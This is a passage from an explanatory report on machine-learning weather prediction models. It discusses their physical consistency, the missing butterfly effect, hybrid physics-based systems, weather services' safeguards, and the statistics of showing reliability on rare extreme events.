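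Smoothing may account for part of this. Suppose the wind 50 km from the centre is equally likely to be 20 or 60 m/s, and each possible storm is in balance. The average wind is 40 m/s, but the average slope fits a wind of about 45 m/s, because the balance contains the square of the wind speed. So even a deterministic model that has learned the balance perfectly will break it if it predicts the average of all possible storms.

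The networks trained on all the data forecast Category 5 storms much better than those trained without strong cyclones, but their wind and pressure were no more consistent with each other. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that enforcing the balance between wind and pressure would be enough to make a model forecast unprecedented storms. Adding the balance to the training loss might teach the network this one relationship, but it might also make the forecasts less accurate or suppress real winds that depart from balance.

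### Windstorm Poly

*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) tested more of these relationships on a finer grid. It compared forecasts of Poly, a severe windstorm that hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023, from Bris, the Norwegian machine-learning model, and the physics-based MEPS. Both models have a 2.5 km grid over the region. Bris was trained on 43 years of ERA5 but only 3.3 years of data at the finer resolution.

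Six hours ahead, Bris placed the storm's centre about 17 km from where the analysis placed it, and MEPS about 14 km. Bris had lower average wind errors than MEPS, both near the surface and higher up, but its strongest wind was 23.5 m/s, compared with 26.1 m/s in MEPS and 26.4 m/s in the analysis. In forecasts made 30 hours ahead, Bris underestimated the strong winds south of the centre by at least 10 m/s.

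| Relationship | What it requires | Bris compared with MEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrostatic balance | The upward pressure force offsets gravity | Similar on average, but with some details missing near the fronts |
| Geostrophic balance | The Coriolis force offsets the pressure force where the flow is nearly straight | Much larger departures, which grew with lead time |
| Continuity | Air from above or below replaces air that spreads out sideways | Partly present in large features, absent at small scales |
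| Gradient-wind balance | Centrifugal and Coriolis forces offset the pressure force around the centre | Smaller departures |

Pasquini and colleagues traced the problem with geostrophic balance to noise between neighbouring grid points, which was present in all of Bris's variables and increased with height and lead time. Smoothing can't explain the problem. The equation for geostrophic balance has no squared terms, so the average of several balanced states is also balanced.

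On a fine grid, even slight noise can upset geostrophic balance. At 55° latitude, an error of one metre in the height difference between points 2.5 km apart changes the implied wind by 33 m/s. On a 31 km grid, the same error changes it by less than 3 m/s. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged the forecasts over squares 32.5 km wide, the noise disappeared and Bris came much closer to balance. They suspect that Bris's mixed grid or its short training at high resolution causes the noise, since they knew of no coarser model of similar design with the same problem.

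Gradient-wind balance gave the opposite result. Departures from balance in Bris mostly stayed within 5 m/s, while those in MEPS and the analysis reached about 15 m/s. This was partly because Pasquini and colleagues had to fit a smooth surface to the pressure field before they could calculate the balance. But many of the larger departures were real effects of Poly's eastward motion, which strengthened the wind on the storm's southern side and weakened it on the northern side. Bris reproduced this difference too weakly. As the lead time grew, the winds and pressure gradients in Bris weakened together, so its storm stayed balanced but became less like the real one.

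Messori and colleagues say Bris compared unfavourably with MEPS because it violated physical balances and missed the peak winds. That is fair for anyone who needed a warning of Poly's worst winds, but Bris had a lower average wind error than MEPS and was closer to gradient-wind balance. One storm isn't enough to tell how often the two models would differ in this way.

A forecast can pass these tests and still miss what makes a weather system dangerous. Machine-learning models timed the December 2022 cold front on the US High Plains better than physics-based models did, but they missed its sharp temperature contrast, as they did in Storm Ciarán. A front with a weaker temperature contrast can still be in balance if its winds change less with height, so a check on balance alone might not reveal the error.

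### The butterfly effect

Physical consistency also concerns how a forecast changes over time, including how fast small errors grow. In the simplest kind of chaos, errors of every size grow at the same rate. If they doubled every two days, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would add about 20 days of useful forecast, and another thousandfold reduction would add 20 more.

According to Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, simulations with physics-based models suggest that tiny errors grow quickly where air rises and water vapour condenses, as in thunderstorms. The errors then spread to larger scales and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Smaller errors grow faster, so reducing them brings less and less benefit, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

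Suppose errors take four days to spread from features 1,000 km across to features 2,000 km across, two days from 500 to 1,000 km, one day from 250 to 500 km, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. The total time, 4 + 2 + 1 + … days, can never exceed eight days, however small the original error. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even near-perfect measurements would not let us forecast indefinitely far ahead.

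*Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports that tiny changes to the starting states of Pangu-Weather forecasts did not grow rapidly, so the model did not reproduce the butterfly effect. According to LMU Munich, where part of the research took place, the model would greatly overestimate how far ahead the weather is predictable.

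*Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to several other models, including GenCast and Aurora, and reports that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of faster early error growth. Others did, but only because graphics processors round numbers slightly during a calculation, and these rounding errors can look like a butterfly effect.

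A user who runs a deterministic model from slightly different starting states could therefore get forecasts that agree too closely, and might conclude that a dangerous storm is very unlikely. Probabilistic models depend less on error growth to make their forecasts differ, because they add randomness inside the network. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compares 50 five-day forecasts from each of several models, all starting on 26 June 2021. From the first time step, the forecasts within each of the GenCast, AIFS ENS and Nvidia FourCastNet 3 ensembles differed about as much as those within the IFS ensemble at wavelengths of about 400 km, where the IFS differences had already reached their maximum.

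The missing butterfly effect may matter little for daily ensemble forecasts, because errors in today's measurements are large enough that the fastest stage of error growth ends almost immediately. It matters more for estimates of how much forecasts could improve. Beucler and colleagues cite studies in which machine-learning models stayed accurate beyond two weeks when started from specially optimised states. These results may show that the weather is predictable that far ahead, but they may also arise because errors grow unrealistically slowly in these models.

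### Forecasting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's, which they call backcasting. The network had the same design and training data as an ordinary forecasting network, but with inputs and outputs swapped.

Backcasting should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing constantly destroy small-scale detail. The spread of heat along a metal bar shows why. A temperature ripple with wavenumber k, which is larger for shorter ripples, fades as

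T(k, t) = T(k, 0) e^(−κk²t)

where κ measures how easily heat spreads. Run backwards, the same equation makes ripples grow. If one ripple fades to a tenth of its size in an hour, it grows tenfold per hour in reverse, and a ripple half as long grows ten thousandfold. Any tiny error in the starting state soon overwhelms the calculation. This is what happened when Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of simple chaotic systems backwards.

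The network trained on ERA5 didn't have this problem. Its backcasts stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for its forecasts. A forecast counts as skilful while its departures from normal have a correlation above 0.6 with the real ones, a standard threshold. The researchers measured this on the height of the 500 hPa surface, which mainly reflects large weather systems. They found the same pattern in networks, including a diffusion model, trained on the simplified climate model PlaSim.

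### What coarse data leave out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the successful backcasts and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which removes small, fast processes or some variables from the training data. ERA5 contains no individual thunderstorms, for example, and most models are trained on it only in steps of 6 to 24 hours.

To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used another simplified system by Lorenz, published in 1996. It has 8 slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design to minimize squared error. The networks differed in whether they were given the fast variables, in the length of their time step, and in whether they predicted the future or the past.

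Networks given only the slow variables at long time steps behaved like today's weather models, with accurate forecasts, usable backcasts and no butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at the shortest time step behaved more like the real system, in that small errors grew rapidly and backcasts failed, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

This is because a network can learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without simulating the small ones. For instance, it can learn that thunderstorms usually warm the air high above a region without predicting where each one will form, so it avoids the errors that would come from misplacing them. In the 1996 system, tiny errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the network trained on coarse data than in the true equations.

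This may also help explain why machine-learning forecasts work at all. Earlier methods looked for a past day that closely resembled today and assumed the weather would develop the same way. One estimate from 1994 was that this would require an archive of about 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that such estimates need revising, partly because errors grow more slowly in a coarse version of the atmosphere. Neural networks also use data more efficiently, for example by learning from similar weather in other regions.

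Smoothing is unlikely to be the main cause of the missing butterfly effect. In the same experiment, networks trained with squared error showed rapid error growth when the training data were complete, while diffusion models trained on coarse data produced sharp forecasts without rapid error growth. Selz and Craig had suspected that the cause was how data assimilation produces the training data, but the data from PlaSim and the 1996 system involved no assimilation.

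### Pangu-Weather in shorter steps

Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test on real weather, because Huawei released four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Users normally rely on the 24-hour network for the long steps and use the others only to fill in the hours between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead ran each network on its own. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. With the shorter step, tiny changes in the starting state also began to grow quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones.

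A simpler explanation for part of this decline is that every pass through the network adds some error, and the 1-hour network takes 48 passes to reach 2.0 days, while the 24-hour network takes only about 9 to reach 9.3 days. In the 1996 system, however, errors in networks given only the slow variables mostly still grew slowly even at the shortest time step, so more passes alone did not produce a butterfly effect there.

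Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network shows the real butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, early error growth would be strongest where rain was falling, but in the network this was not always so. The network also produced too much variation at the smallest scales and could become unstable near the poles. The simplified system is therefore better evidence for their explanation than Pangu-Weather is.

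They compare the loss of small scales to the omission of sound waves, which many physics-based models leave out because they barely affect the weather. Thunderstorms and other small-scale processes, however, do affect the weather and cause much of the damage in extreme events. It is not yet known whether their absence from the training data contributes to the models' trouble with gray swans.

### Signs that the models have learned real dynamics

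There is evidence that the networks learn more than how weather maps usually change, although their successful backcasts might suggest otherwise. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) put Pangu-Weather through four classic atmospheric-science experiments that do not resemble its training data. They started from a steady, time-averaged atmosphere, which never occurs in reality, and added local disturbances.

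In one of four experiments, Hakim and Masanam added a constant source of heat in the tropics. The model produced the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts near such a source, known as the Matsuno–Gill response, and large waves that travelled towards the middle latitudes. A network that had only memorised typical sequences of weather maps would be unlikely to respond this way. Hakim and Masanam concluded from all four experiments that the model had learned realistic physics.

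These disturbances were unusual in form but not extreme in strength. A model could learn how waves travel through the atmosphere and still be unable to forecast a hurricane stronger than any in its training data, so the results of Hakim and Masanam are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues.

Models also differ in which physical relationships they have learned, so evidence from one may not hold for another. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested FourCastNet, GraphCast, Aurora and Prithvi WxC. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers replaced one variable, such as temperature, with perfect values and checked whether the model then corrected the others. Aurora and Prithvi WxC, which are "foundation" models trained for many tasks, spread the correction sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed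 that this mostly fails.

### Building the physics in

NeuralGCM, from Google Research and partners, is a single hybrid model, unlike the operational hybrids that combine two separate models. A conventional physics-based program solves the equations for large-scale flow, and a neural network adds the effects of smaller processes such as cloud formation, so NeuralGCM does not have to learn all its physics from data.

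*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* tests whether this design moves energy between scales more realistically. On balance, energy in the atmosphere passes from small features to larger ones. Over four and a half days, the IFS ensemble lost energy at small scales and gained it at the largest. The paper reports that NeuralGCM's ensemble version came closest to this pattern. GenCast and AIFS ENS instead accumulated energy at small scales, although the total energy at each scale looked realistic.

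Even with built-in physics, NeuralGCM had too little energy at wavelengths below about 570 km, probably in part because its physics program filters out the shortest waves to stay stable. Small differences between its forecasts also didn't grow as they should, and Selz and Craig found no butterfly effect in it either. Its grid spacing of 1.4°, more than 150 km at the equator, is much too coarse to simulate thunderstorms.

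The energy test measures how the energy at each scale changes but doesn't track where that energy goes, so a model that merely smooths away small features would also seem to pass their energy to larger scales. The test used only one starting date, so its result suggests, but doesn't establish, that hybrid models handle extremes better.

### Balance as a warning sign

Before an event, a weather service can check a forecast's physical balance but cannot yet calculate its error. Sun and colleagues say that early signs of a failing model would be valuable, since their networks trained without strong cyclones underestimated the Category 5 storms with no sign that they were doing so. Gradient-wind balance would have been a poor warning sign in that experiment, because the networks that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well would have failed the check along with those that missed them.

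The same check would have failed in the opposite way for Storm Poly, because the storm Bris forecast was closer to balance than the one in MEPS but had winds that were much too weak. A user who needs the peak wind learns more from how the model has done on similar storms than from this check.

Broken balances matter more when a user calculates something from differences between neighbouring grid points, such as how fast air is rising, which helps determine where heavy rain falls. In Bris, the noise made the horizontal spreading of air so erratic that estimates of rising air based on it would be unreliable at small scales. Averaging over 32.5 km removes the noise, but also most of the detail that a 2.5 km grid is meant to provide.

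A balance check could still provide a useful warning if departures from balance that were unusually large for a given model tended to precede unusually large errors. Testing this would require one model's forecasts of many storms, including storms it forecast well.

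## How do weather services guard against rare failures?

Weather services run machine-learning models alongside physics-based ones, test them before each upgrade, correct their known errors and leave the final warning to human forecasters. These measures work best against faults that recur often enough for someone to notice, and less well against a failure that first appears in an unprecedented storm.

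### Two systems side by side

ECMWF made the single-forecast version of AIFS operational in February 2025, with round-the-clock support. It added the ensemble version on 1 July 2025, to run alongside the physics-based IFS (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF, Florian Pappenberger, now the centre's Director-General, described the two systems as complementary and left users to decide which suits them. Europe's flood-forecasting services plot the AIFS forecast on the same chart as the range of forecasts from the IFS ensemble, so forecasters can see when the two disagree.

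*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes three systems that NOAA put into operation in December 2025. AIGFS is a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further, partly on the starting states of its physics-based model, GFS. An AIGFS forecast takes about 0.3% of the computing that a GFS forecast needs. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 such forecasts, and HGEFS combines these with the 31 forecasts of GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble.

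HGEFS was more accurate than either of its halves on all the main atmospheric variables. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size σ, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the average of the two has an RMSE of

σ √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two models' forecasts lowers the error by 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by only 2.5% if the correlation is 0.9. A second model therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is no more accurate.

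Blending can also hide a danger that appears in only one model's forecasts. HGEFS predicted hurricane tracks better than GEFS but intensity worse, presumably because the AI half makes storms too weak. Suppose 12 of the 31 physics-based forecasts show a major hurricane and none of the 31 AI forecasts does. The chance of a major hurricane is 39% in the physics-based ensemble but 19% in the blend. Users can see this disagreement only if they receive the two ensembles' forecasts separately.

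### What a model has to pass before adoption

ECMWF tests an IFS upgrade in three phases. The first consists of scientific and technical tests. In the second, the new version runs in real time, and in the third, outside users receive test forecasts and can report problems. For the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF scheduled the third phase to start on 19 February, nearly three months before the new version went live. AIFS ENS also went through a test phase with outside users, and ECMWF published scorecards of the model's average errors by variable, region and lead time.

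One of these tests revealed a serious problem. In a two-month trial described in *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026), ECMWF started several machine-learning models from the upgraded system's analyses. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, but GraphCast, Aurora and the existing AIFS did worse. Developers had given those three models extra training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which makes forecasts more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in those analyses.

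The new analyses estimated current weather more accurately than the old ones, but the AI forecasts made from them were worse. ECMWF retrained AIFS and upgraded both systems on the same day. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn that other organisations can expect similar effects if their models start from ECMWF's analyses. A service that skipped this kind of trial might discover the problem only after its forecasts had worsened.

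ECMWF considers more than average error when choosing a version of AIFS. The retrained single-forecast AIFS smooths less than its predecessor but has a slightly higher RMSE. Chantry and colleagues still considered its forecast more useful.

Scorecards can miss a local fault completely. The first operational AIFS predicted rain day after day at certain grid points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* traces it to a false link between soil moisture and rain, which the network learned because training gave soil moisture too much weight. ECMWF cut that weight by a factor of 100 and released a corrected version in July 2025. The two versions had equivalent average skill, so average scores would not have shown which one had the fault.

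ECMWF keeps public lists of such weaknesses, which help forecasters decide when to distrust a model. The list for the single-forecast AIFS includes winds that are too weak around cyclones and occasional rain without cloud. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes unphysical patterns around high mountains, mainly in forecasts beyond ten days. Users could spot the false rain because it recurred in the same places, but when a model badly underestimates one exceptional storm, there is no recurring error to notice beforehand.

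### Shared starting states

Running an AI model alongside a physics-based one gives less protection if both depend on the same input. AIFS ENS starts from the state that ECMWF's data assimilation produces for the IFS, and NOAA's AIGEFS starts from the same set of states as GEFS. If sparse observations leave a developing storm out of the shared starting state, agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence that no storm is coming.

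The AI models that different services run are also related to each other, although Ben Bouallègue and colleagues welcome the growing number of them as a diverse set for users to compare. NOAA's AIGFS and the Canadian weather service's GEML are both based on GraphCast and were trained further on ECMWF data. They may therefore share weaknesses on rare events, as the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested on record-breaking weather seemed to.

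ECMWF is developing a prototype network, AI-DOP, to remove the dependence on an analysis by forecasting directly from observations. In slides from May, ECMWF (2026) showed the network predicting the microwave signal a satellite would measure over sea ice, including during a rapid freeze, although its training data contained no maps of ice cover. It can also predict winds in places without wind measurements, which suggests it has learned how different kinds of observations relate to each other.

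Such a system could be a useful check even before it is as accurate as the IFS or AIFS. If its errors were 20% larger than theirs and had a correlation of 0.5 with them, a plain average of its forecast and one of theirs would still have an error about 5% lower than the better forecast alone. ECMWF describes standalone machine-learning systems as not yet operationally proven, and AIFS still needs the conventional analysis to run.

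### Correcting forecasts with past errors

The statistical correction that most services apply to a model's output can be quite simple. In one common method for temperature, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = a + b m, variance = c + d s²

Here m is the average of the ensemble and s² is its variance. The service chooses the constants a, b, c and d that would have given the lowest CRPS over a set of past forecasts. If an ensemble is usually 1 °C too cool and its forecasts are too close together, the correction raises the forecast temperature and widens the spread.

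The same tools work on AI forecasts. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) applied the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system, unchanged, to AIFS, and accuracy improved about as much as it did for physics-based forecasts.

More elaborate corrections use machine learning. Messori and colleagues cite a system for the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing that cut HRES's temperature errors by 48% and its wind errors by 29% in the mountains. Another system predicted wind gusts during storms in the north-eastern United States with 47% less error than a regional physics-based model. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition to forecast several weeks ahead, a system that corrected both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS came first for every variable and lead time.

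A correction is trained mostly on ordinary days, so it may work less well on a record-breaking one. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, for example, correction caused the IFS ensemble to predict too many heat records. Developers can give rare cases more weight in training. Maier-Gerber and colleagues did this with rapidly strengthening storms when they trained their correction for AIFS's hurricane winds. In August 2026, they still had to build a real-time version and stress-test it with specialist forecasters from national weather services.

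### Steering a physics-based model

AI models are strongest on large weather systems, while physics-based models produce more realistic fine detail. *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* (Husain, Separovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining these strengths through a method called spectral nudging. The physics-based model runs as usual, except that spectral nudging pulls its largest weather patterns slightly towards those in an AI forecast at every time step.

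Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, applied the method to the IFS. In simplified form, the calculation is

∂X/∂t = (physics) − (X_IFS − X_AIFS) / τ

X stands for temperature (adjusted for humidity) or the rotation of the wind, and τ is 12 hours. If nothing else changed the two forecasts, the gap between them would shrink to 37% of its original size after 12 hours and 14% after 24. The extra term affects only patterns with wavelengths above about 2,000 km, and smaller features develop according to the physics.

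The hybrid improved large-scale forecasts by up to 1.5 days of lead time in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere, and it produced fewer very poor forecasts. It needed about 13% more computing than the IFS alone. In forecasts of October 2025's Storm Amy made almost five days ahead, AIFS underestimated the strongest winds over western Scotland, while the hybrid came closest to the analysed storm. The hybrid also improved forecasts of hurricane tracks, but its forecasts of hurricane intensity were about as poor as those of the IFS.

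An ensemble version steers each of 50 IFS forecasts towards a separate AI forecast, which preserves the range of possible outcomes. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) report that scores for upper-air temperature and wind in the tropics improved by up to 25%. Near the surface, improvements reached 15% when measured against ECMWF's own analysis, but were typically only 1–3% when measured against weather station observations.

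Canada made a hybrid of this kind operational in May 2026. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) had compared it with the existing system for more than a year, while meteorologists checked its forecasts of temperature, rain and storms. The Canadian hybrids have brought almost no improvement in the first 72 hours of a forecast, according to Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026) in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*. They can therefore give earlier notice of a storm but add little to the warnings issued in the three days before it arrives.

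Messori and colleagues also cite a Chinese hybrid by Su and colleagues (2026), which steers a national physics-based model towards FuXi's forecasts. The hybrid kept the physics-based model's skill at forecasting rain and cyclone intensity, and gained FuXi's skill at forecasting cyclone tracks and where rain would fall.

An AI forecast can also supply the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model, as Pangu-Weather did for the July 2023 floods in northern China. This extended useful rain forecasts to 8.5 days, compared with 3 days using GFS, but a more accurate physics-based model than GFS might have achieved part of that gain.

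A hybrid, which steers the large-scale patterns in a physics-based forecast towards an AI forecast, probably protects better against the AI model's failures on unprecedented weather when the event is small. A hurricane's core is far too small for the steering to affect directly, so the physics can still produce a storm stronger than any in the training data. A large heatwave may be big enough to be steered, and if the AI forecast made it too cool, the steering would pull the physics-based forecast towards the same error.

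### When a small probability justifies action

Even an accurate forecast prevents damage only if someone acts on it. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the event has probability p. Without protection the expected loss is pL, so protection is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

The port in the earlier example faces a 30% chance of winds that endanger its cranes. If stopping work costs €50,000 and an accident would cost €500,000, the port should stop whenever the chance is above 10%, so it should stop here. A second port with the same forecast but only €100,000 at risk should stop only above 50%, so it keeps working.

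If a model underestimates the danger and gives a 5% chance instead of 30%, the second port's decision stays the same. But the first port now keeps working and faces an expected loss of €150,000 instead of a certain cost of €50,000. Underestimating rare events therefore does the most harm to users who could protect themselves cheaply and have much to lose.

Olivetti and colleagues (2026), whose study Messori and colleagues review, applied this reasoning and found that HRES is the better choice for users whose protection is cheap, while AIFS is better for those whose protection is expensive. The better model also varied by location and weather variable.

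When one model catches more extremes and another raises fewer false alarms, the one that warns more often is better for users whose C/L (the cost of protection divided by the possible loss) is below the share of its extra warnings that prove correct. For every 100 heat records in the 2022 test by Biegert and colleagues, HRES forecast 152 and was right about 53, while Aurora forecast 38 and was right about 27. So 26 of the 114 extra warnings from HRES were correct, or 23%. Users whose protection costs less than 23% of the possible loss would have done better with HRES, and everyone else with Aurora. This assumes that they used the forecasts uncorrected and that every record would have caused the same loss.

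### The forecaster's judgment

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) treats AI forecasts as one source of guidance among several. Hogsett says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the centre tested the new models thoroughly with partners before using them in operational decisions. Forecasters then brought them in gradually during the 2025 season as they gained experience. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that Google let specialists run its model on past storms before the season began.

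Hogsett answered "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI would replace human forecasters, arguing that lives would be at greater risk without experts to evaluate the models and communicate the danger. Hogsett also described the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model. The 2025 and 2026 results for hurricane tracks contradict this at most lead times, so the case for human forecasters now depends more on what average errors don't measure.

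Google DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, but James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast was more consistent, settling on the right track sooner and with steadier timing (WPLG Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

Human forecasters can catch a rare failure only if they have reason to doubt the model. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones gave no such reason, so a forecaster would have needed other evidence, such as satellite images or a physics-based forecast of a stronger storm.

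When models disagree, forecasters know that something may be wrong, but not which model to believe. For Hurricane Isaias, a forecaster who trusted the physics-based ensembles over the AI models would have made the warning worse.

### What would be lost without physics-based models

A service could stop running its physics-based model for forecasts up to two weeks ahead but keep it for data assimilation. This would save much of the computing and still provide the AI models' starting states. But the service would lose the steered hybrids, many specialised products and its main independent check on the AI forecasts. Environment and Climate Change Canada considers current AI models unsuitable for operations on their own, partly because they predict too few variables. ECMWF likewise considers that only its physics-based and hybrid systems can supply the full range of products at the resolution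 users need.

If a weather service gave up its physics-based model entirely, it would also lose data assimilation in its present form. AIFS would have no starting state, and developers would have no new reanalyses like ERA5 to train on, so their training data would become less representative as the climate warms. Physics-based models also remain the only forecasting tools whose basic equations do not come from past weather. Nobody has measured how much better they would forecast a real gray swan, but if one occurred, a service that had retired them would have no physics-based forecast to compare with its machine-learning forecast.

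ECMWF also has reasons to reduce the dependence. It estimates that AIFS brought gains equal to about ten years of ordinary research, and a system that learned directly from observations would be less exposed to changes in the supercomputer market. The centre is testing a finer grid for part of its data assimilation, with a spacing of 20 km instead of 40 km, while also developing models that would not need data assimilation.

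## How much testing would show that a model is reliable in rare conditions?

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, a weather service would need about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. The most dangerous kinds of weather are too rare to provide that many. With only a few cases, the service could find a frequent fault but could not rule out a rare one.

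### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of Category 5 storms. The service has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as giving a major hurricane less than a 10% chance three days ahead. If the storms are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

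p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations. The paper gives the rule for n above 30, and the exact formula is better for smaller n.

Sun and colleagues found 20 storms for their Category 5 test in six years of ERA5 data. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that rate.

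| Storms without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | about 1 |
| 20 | 14% | 6 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 |

ERA5 understates the number of such storms, but even at twice ERA5's rate, collecting the number of storms in the last row would take 450 years. If a model fails in one of 20 storms, the bound rises to 22%, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 storms.

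An unreliable model can easily pass a short test. One that fails on 5% of storms has a 36% chance of getting through a test of 20 storms without a failure.

Twenty storms are enough to find a consistent fault, however. In 2025, AIFS's wind forecasts for tropical cyclones were on average almost 29 knots too low. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15 knots, the average over 20 independent storms has a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3 knots, so a bias of 29 knots would be obvious.

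The rule of three ignores anything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use such knowledge, and warn that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire in later decisions. In a simple version of this approach, an analyst treats prior knowledge as equivalent to one failure in m earlier cases. After n more cases without a failure, the expected failure rate is

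1 / (m + n)

An analyst who starts by considering every failure rate equally likely has m = 2, and after 20 storms without a failure expects a failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. Another analyst, impressed by the model's record on weaker storms, might choose m = 500 and expect a rate of about 0.2%. That lower estimate rests almost entirely on the weaker storms, which can be a poor guide to stronger ones. Versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on Category 1 and 2 storms but failed on Category 5.

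### Thousands of records from a few events

The 162,751 heat records that Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 look like more than enough cases, but a single heatwave can produce thousands of them. If n cases come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information on the average error as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. Suppose every heatwave produced 1,000 records. With a correlation of 0.5, the 162,751 records would be worth about 325 independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.1 about 1,600. Halving the grid spacing would produce four times as many records, but also four times as many per heatwave, so the effective sample size would barely change.

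Forecast errors are usually less correlated than the weather itself, because a good forecast already accounts for much of what neighbouring places have in common. Biegert and colleagues make this point about the confidence intervals in their October study, which were calculated as if scores were independent in time and space, but they add that allowing for dependence would probably widen the intervals. Errors may be more correlated in the failures that matter most, since a model that misses a large heatwave is likely to miss it across the whole region.

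Even before any such adjustment, Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 heat, 203 cold and 200 wind cases at their most extreme threshold. WeatherNext 2's good result on the cold cases may therefore come from only a few cold spells.

Most of the main comparisons use a single test year, either 2020 or 2022. A year contains only one summer in each hemisphere, and one persistent weather pattern can cause a large share of that year's records. Testing more models on the same year helps rank them but doesn't add weather events to the sample.

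### Why old evidence loses value

In a stable climate, the chance that a new year breaks a record set over n earlier years is 1/(n + 1), because each year is equally likely to be the most extreme. After the 43 years from 1979 to 2021, the chance would be 2.3% for any given place and month. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research showing that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, and projections that the margins between new and old records will grow.

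A model's failure rate can rise even if the model stays the same, because the mix of record-breaking events can change. Suppose it fails on 1% of ordinary records and 20% of records broken by a wide margin. If wide-margin records make up 2% of all records, the overall failure rate is 1.4%. If their share grows to 10%, the rate roughly doubles to 2.9%. A test on past records would have measured the lower rate correctly, but a service that relied on it later would underestimate how often the model fails.

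Retraining also weakens past evidence, because the model in use is no longer the one that passed the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raised a similar problem with software repairs, which can introduce new faults with no limit to the harm they might do. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining can change a whole network at once, so it deserves at least as much caution. A model that its developers replace after a year will have met perhaps four Category 5 storms, and even a perfect record on four storms would only bound its failure rate at 53%.

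Testing a new model on old storms is fair only if those storms were not in its training data. Adding recent years to the training data usually makes a model more useful but leaves fewer years for testing. For example, Biegert and colleagues point out that their test year, 2020, falls within the period used to fine-tune the operational GraphCast. A developer can test a version trained without the latest years, then add those years to the training data for the operational version. A weather service using that version has to assume that the earlier test results still apply, which is easier to check for average weather than for rare storms.

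### What the 1993 papers on critical software showed

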